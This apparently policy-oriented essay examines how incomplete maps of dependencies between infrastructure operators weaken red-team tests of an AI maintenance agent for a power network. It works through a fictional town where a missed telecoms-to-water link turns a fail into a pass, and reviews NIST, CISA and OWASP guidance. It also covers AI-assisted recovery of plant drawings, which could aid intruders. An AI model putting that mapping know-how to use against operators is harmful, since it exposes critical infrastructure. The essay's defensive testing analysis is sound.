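If an attacker and a defender use the same model, the one with the better documents should get the better map. In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to recover the connections in two engineering drawings of industrial plants. When they added a short description of the process and a document of general engineering rules, but kept the model and procedure the same, the share of connections recovered rose from 50% to 81% for one drawing and from 38% to 74% for the other.

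The maps still contained many mistakes. Even with the extra material, the model missed an average of about 10 of the 53 connections in the simpler drawing. Correcting its map took about 24 changes in all, so it must also have added or mislabelled things.

An outsider could have supplied some of the same help, since the engineering rules were general knowledge, and this weakens the result as evidence for the defenders' advantage. When Zhu and colleagues added only the description of the process, in a different procedure, the share of correct connections rose by just 4 percentage points for one drawing and 8 for the other. The operator's bigger advantage is having the drawing, since companies often treat such drawings as confidential, but an intruder who steals it gains the same advantage.

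Even the operator lacks some of the documents needed to identify dependencies between companies, because some of the facts are only in its suppliers' files. *Assessing flood-conditioned power dependency of urban rail transit* (2026), a study of how floods affect the power supply of city railways, notes that researchers often can't get detailed data on dependencies between assets either, because the data are scarce or sensitive.

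Operators could pool their documents, but they would need permission from one another. If ten companies made separate agreements in pairs, they would need

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

agreements. If they all gave their documents to one trusted body, they would need only ten, but that body would then have a tempting collection to protect.

Confidentiality can also limit which models defenders use, since sending sensitive plant drawings to a commercial model raises concerns, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The Louisiana team avoided this by running everything locally, but small local models have done worst at finding connections. An intruder can use whichever model works best, unless the company behind it notices and cuts off access.

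Defenders may be able to narrow this gap. There are larger open-weight models than those in the Louisiana test, although size alone did not help much with diagrams. In the test by Guo and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% for connections, only 8.6 points more than the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Training on similar diagrams helped more, raising the smaller model's score to 91.6%, ahead of GPT-5.6. But on the real diagrams it scored only 68.6% and 53.2% for the two styles, well behind GPT-5.6, so a good score on practice diagrams may not carry over to an operator's own drawings.

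Being able to check answers with the people who run the equipment may matter more to defenders than which model they use. The Louisiana software produced 2,692 different entities, or about 300 per project, while the human reference had about 32 per project. An engineer who knew the site could probably cross out many of the extra ones quickly, though the researchers have not measured how long that takes.

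## What incomplete maps mean for testing AI agents

The fictional town's power company wants an AI agent to plan its maintenance. The agent would choose which equipment to switch off and when, and could cut up to 40% of the town's power at a time. Before giving it access to the real network, the company has a red team test it in a simulation. The power and water companies have agreed that the agent fails if any of its plans would cut the town's water supply by more than 15%.

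The simulation needs a dependency map to calculate how a loss of power affects the water supply. The testers' map shows that telecoms and water both need power, which the power company knows because both are its customers. It doesn't show that the waterworks controls its pumps through a data link from the telecoms company, because the power company isn't involved in that arrangement. Haimes and Jiang's loss equation gives different results with and without that link on the map.

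| | Testers' map | Complete map |
|---|---|---|
| Power the agent switches off | 40% | 40% |
| Telecoms lost | 20% | 20% |
| Water lost directly | 12% | 12% |
| Water lost through telecoms | Not counted | 8% |
| Total water lost | 12% | 20% |
| Result (limit 15%) | Pass | Fail |

The agent gives the same permitted order in both columns, so more test runs would not reveal the error. Repetition helps testers catch rare behaviour. An agent that does something dangerous once in 200 runs has about a 95% chance of getting through ten runs without doing it, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000. Here the predicted loss would be 12% in all 1,000 runs, and the testers would become more confident in the wrong answer.

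The missing arrow can also lead the company to set the limit too high. On the complete map, every 10 points of lost power reduces the water supply by 5 points, so the company should let the agent switch off no more than 30% of the power. On the testers' map, the reduction is only 3 points, so the company might raise the limit to 50%. If the agent then cut that much power, the town would lose a quarter of its water.

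Testers can work out how strong a dependency they don't know about would have to be to change the result. The predicted loss of 12% is three points below the limit, and telecoms lose 20%, so the agent would fail if the waterworks took on more than 3/20 = 15% of telecoms' loss. (The true figure in the town is 40%.) The testers could report that the agent passes provided the waterworks takes on no more than 15%, and someone could ring the water manager to check. With three companies this takes one phone call. With a hundred systems and 9,900 possible dependencies, the testers would have to choose which ones to ask about, and could start with those where even a weak dependency would turn a pass into a fail.

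The length of the test matters too, because the table assumes that the backups have run out. With the town's batteries and generator, a 40% cut doesn't reduce the water supply for the first eight hours, then reduces it by 8% until hour 24 and by 20% after that. If the simulation covered only six hours, the agent would pass even with the complete map. The company could also make the agent acceptable by limiting each cut to, say, 20 hours, but it would need to know about both backups to choose that limit.

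### Where a test relies on dependencies

Red-teamers usually begin by agreeing which systems the agent may touch. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA advise developers to give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any restrictions. The power company's agent stays within its scope because it only touches the power network, but the harm happens at the waterworks. Testers therefore also need a list of the systems that the agent's permitted actions could harm, and they can't write it without knowing which systems depend on which others.

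Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most current AI testing looks for flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact. They recommend testing the whole system as well as the model, with teams from several disciplines. A team testing a power company's agent should probably include a water engineer.

Knowledge of dependencies also affects how serious an action looks. Much the same command to open a circuit breaker might darken a furniture shop or drain the batteries at a telephone exchange. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The town's agent would arguably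 cause neither, because the company had allowed it to switch off 40%. Someone could argue that it broke an implicit policy against harming the waterworks, but neither the agent nor the company could have foreseen the full harm from the map they had. The company could therefore record no incident even if taps ran dry.

A test environment leaves out any dependency missing from the map behind it. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in safety-critical control rooms, uses a closed text simulation of a plant with a fixed catalogue of process variables, alarms and subsystems. Five agents with different roles run the plant together. At every step the software recalculates whether each of six safety functions is intact, degraded or lost, and it ends the run as soon as one is lost. This is a good design for comparing agents, because they all face the same plant and nothing real can break.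 But the simulation can't test for the loss of a safety function outside those six. If a real plant relied on a neighbour's data link that the simulation left out, the results would not show it.

More realistic environments don't automatically solve this. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) criticises earlier environments for tools that always return the same output, or for covering only a few narrow settings. It offers more than 50 environments that reproduce the interfaces agents use. Its designers also wanted testers to be able to reset each environment to a chosen state and repeat a test exactly. These features make the agent's tools more realistic, but an infrastructure test also needs to model neighbouring systems realistically. A simulated control room could look perfect on screen while the simulated waterworks behind it had no data link.

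Before trying the agent on the real network, the power company would want to warn anyone else the test might affect. Suppose the town's hospital has its own generators and replies that it can manage without the grid for three days. An outage could still cut off its water on the second day. The hospital answered correctly, but the power company had asked only about power because it had no other dependency in mind.

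NIST, NSA and CISA include coordination with affected third parties among their ten practices, and recommend setting up channels through which those parties can report incidents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook for rogue agents leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Reporting channels help only if people know whom to report to. If the data link failed, the water manager would ring the telecoms company first, and it might take a while before anyone thought of the power company's AI agent.

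### What published guidance asks for

The main guidance on AI agents is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to identify dependencies outside their own organisation. Some of the guidance comes closer than the rest to recommending it.

The guidance closest to the town's case is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States. It advises operators to list their AI components and anything that relies on them, and to ask vendors how the AI is built into a product and where its models run. If a vendor has already tested a product, it advises operators to find out whether the tests included dependencies, and gives operating system versions and protocols as examples. A waterworks that asked these questions would learn a lot about its AI supplier.

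CISA and its partners also mention a higher risk of cascading failure, because AI can tie actions more closely together. But they don't ask an operator to find out what its customers or neighbours depend on, so the power company could follow every principle and still have the map that gives 12%.

In their joint key practices, NIST, NSA and CISA say that organisations should use AI systems as red-teamers only where actions outside the agreed scope "could not result in harm to critical systems". This is a sensible rule, but an organisation needs a good dependency map to know whether it is following it. The agencies list red-teaming for critical systems among the areas for future work.

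NIST is also planning a guide for infrastructure operators. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note from April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) promise that the guide will support rigorous testing and more visibility across the AI supply chain. One of their examples is an AI-powered digital twin, a continuously updated simulation, that keeps data centres running in an emergency without overloading fragile utilities. Building it would require knowing how the data centres and utilities depend on each other. The note doesn't mention mapping dependencies between operators, but the guide is still being planned, and NIST is asking for suggestions.

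The other NIST projects deal with neighbouring problems:

- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. By late October 2026, the project page offered an outline only for predictive AI. The overlays are meant to protect information and users, and the people who drink the town's water aren't users of the power company's agent.
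- NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents in November and is taking comments until 18 December. The town's agent fails without any attacker.
- NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. The water company is none of these.
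- ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a programme on industry standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity.

NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, from which the key practices borrow, goes further in one respect. It asks organisations to understand which outside services they depend on and who depends on theirs. That covers only direct dependencies, which the power company in the example already knows. The company doesn't know about a dependency between two of its customers.

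In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of ten risks for AI agents, which it says more than 100 experts helped write (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the ten as responses to real incidents. Two of them sound as if they are about dependencies. The supply-chain risk concerns components an agent picks up while running, such as tools someone has tampered with. The other is "cascading failures", which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines as one fault spreading "across agents, tools, and workflows" until it affects the whole system.

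In the town, the failure spreads across a power line, a telephone exchange and a set of pumps, with only one agent involved. A generous reader could stretch the definition to cover this. *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide to the OWASP entry by the security company Adversa AI, includes an agent that receives bad sensor data at a power grid or water plant and sets off miscalculations in connected systems, but even there the failure spreads from agent to agent. A tester who worked through the list would have good reason to examine the agent's connections to other software, but little prompting to ask what the waterworks relies on.

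| Guidance | What it asks organisations to look at | Dependencies between other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, principles for operational technology | AI components, equipment that relies on them, the vendor's supply chain | Not requested |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, key practices | The agent's task, access and means of communication | Needed to apply the rule on AI red-teamers, but with further work to come |
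| Sheh and Stanley, planned guide for infrastructure | Testing and the AI supply chain | Not mentioned in the concept note |
| OWASP, ten risks for agents | Tampered components, and faults that spread through agents and software | Outside the usual definitions |

This gap is understandable because an operator often can't discover how its customers depend on one another, and guidance that told it to do so would mostly produce guesses. Texas needed two new laws to get this information for gas and electricity. But guidance could include an easier task, which is for testers to record which dependencies they assumed and which of them someone had confirmed. The power company's report would then have included the fact that nobody had checked for links between telecoms and water.

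### Simulation or the real network

A simulation contains only the dependencies its builders put in, while a live test on the real network could reveal one that nobody had suspected, such as a data link. But a live test could also damage equipment or cut off service to people who never agreed to take part.

CISA and its partners advise operators to start with equipment built for testing, then use more realistic systems that include real hardware, and move to live operation only after enough testing elsewhere. They urge caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because a problem can grow before staff notice it. They also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. This is good advice for finding faults in the agent, but it does less about faults in the map, since an engineer asked to approve a 40% cut will probably consult the same map the testers used and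 approve it.

A live test might not reveal the missing arrow either. If the power company let the agent cut 40% of the power for two hours on a quiet night, the exchange would run on its batteries and the town would lose no water, so the testers would be falsely reassured. The test would have to last more than eight hours to show any effect, and by then real households would be short of water.

Engineers could learn more by testing the dependency without the agent. With both companies' consent, they might disconnect the data link for ten minutes while crews stood by to work the pumps by hand. This test is cheaper and safer than a long power cut, but someone first has to suspect that the pumps depend on the link.

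Testers can also check the map against past outages, where the actual damage is known. If the town had once lost 40% of its power for two days and 20% of its water with it, the testers could simulate that cut and see that the simulation predicted a water loss of only 12%. They would then know not to trust the agent's pass, though they still wouldn't know what the map was missing. They would learn more about the map from a few such comparisons than from any number of runs with the agent. Testers can't make this check for a town that has never had a long power cut.

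On balance, it makes sense to test the agent mainly in simulation and to use the real network mainly to check the simulation. The simulation should also come first, because Pendleton and colleagues warned in their Carnegie paper that changes may be very expensive once AI is part of a control system.

A test result also needs an expiry date. If the water company installed a second, independent data link, the loss would fall back to 12% and the failing agent would pass. If the telecoms company later took over both links and ran them from one exchange, the agent would fail again. The agent's software would be the same throughout, so a rule that required new tests only after software updates would not trigger a retest after either change.

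### Giving testers the map

The simplest way to fix the test is to give the red team the best map available, but every copy of that map must then be protected. CISA and its partners say that network diagrams, asset inventories and similar engineering data are highly valuable to attackers and stay that way for a long time. They also advise against exposing data from live systems in test environments. A specialist testing firm that worked for thirty utilities could end up with a collection more attractive to attackers than any single client's.

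An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the work on its own premises and removing names and places from the map. The testers need to know that a loss at one node causes half that loss at another, but not where either node is. Hines and colleagues could likewise study power failures without real locations. Removing names, however, makes mistakes harder to spot, because people spot them by recognising things. A water engineer might object at once if a map had no arrow from "telephone exchange" to "pumping station", but "node 9" and "node 14" would mean nothing to her. It would be sensible for the engineers to check the named map before the testers receive the anonymous one.

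The testers could also do without the map if a regulator held it and answered limited questions. The power company might ask, "Would switching off 40% of our supply for two days cut the town's water by more than 15%?" The regulator would answer yes, and the company would lower the agent's limit without learning about the data link. Texas already lets electricity companies see part of its map, so answering their questions would extend that access.

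This arrangement is promising only if the regulator can also answer "we don't know". A "no" based on a map that also lacks the data link would be worse than silence, because the power company would stop looking. Such gaps are likely, as Texas found with its local power lines. Each answer also reveals a little of the map, so the regulator would have to limit the questions and record who asked them. A bare "yes" doesn't help the company much with repairs. The company can make the agent more cautious, but it can't suggest a second data link to a waterworks whose problem it doesn't know about. The regulator would have to raise the problem with the water company.

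### Giving the agent the map

An agent with its own copy of the map could plan better, as GPT-4 did with organised records in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's maintenance tests. It might see that the exchange was already on batteries and postpone a job.

Someone could then steal the map from the agent too. Copies could end up in the agent's stored notes, in its logs and on the servers of the company that runs the model. CISA and its partners advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially ones that outside parties host. They warn that a model trained on readings from industrial equipment may retain them for longer than the operator intended. They also want operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, which is necessary for oversight but creates more copies to guard.

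NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent only the access to sensitive information that its task requires. For routine maintenance, that may be very little. Engineers can use the complete map to work out the 30% limit, and separate software can block any order that exceeds it. The agent doesn't need the information behind the limit. This arrangement is less flexible, since a larger cut might be harmless on a day when the exchange has a spare generator. The company could let the agent submit such plans to an engineer who has the map.

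If the company decides that the agent does need a map, the red team should use a map of a fictional town to test how well the agent keeps it confidential. If parts of that map turn up in the agent's messages or in files where they don't belong, the company learns about the problem without exposing a real map.

### Publishing the results

The same maintenance agent might be offered to fifty towns, each with a power company that doesn't know how its customers depend on one another. If the first town keeps a failed test secret, the others may repeat the mistake. But a full report would reveal to everyone that the waterworks relies on a particular exchange and how long the batteries last.

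CISA has published red-team results without naming the organisations. In August 2026 it described simulated attacks on a water facility and a government organisation (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). The red team got into both. The water facility quickly detected and blocked the intrusion, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Readers don't need to know which organisation it was to learn from this that alerts are of little use unless someone responds to them.

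The power company could publish a similar account, saying that an agent passed with a predicted water loss of 12%, then failed at 20% when testers added a dependency between two of the operator's customers. That is enough to prompt another company to check its own map. The telecoms and water companies should get the full version because they can fix the link. Removing names hides less when few sites fit the description. In a country with only two operators of some kind of plant, naming the sector would nearly identify the site. In such cases it would be better to wait until the operator had fixed the problem, or to combine several results in one report.

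Passes should be reported as carefully as failures, because an agent's vendor will want to advertise them. A published pass should include the date of the map, the length of the longest simulated outage and the unconfirmed dependencies. A buyer in another town could then see that "safe up to 40%" applied only to one town's map, and that she would have to repeat the calculation with her own.
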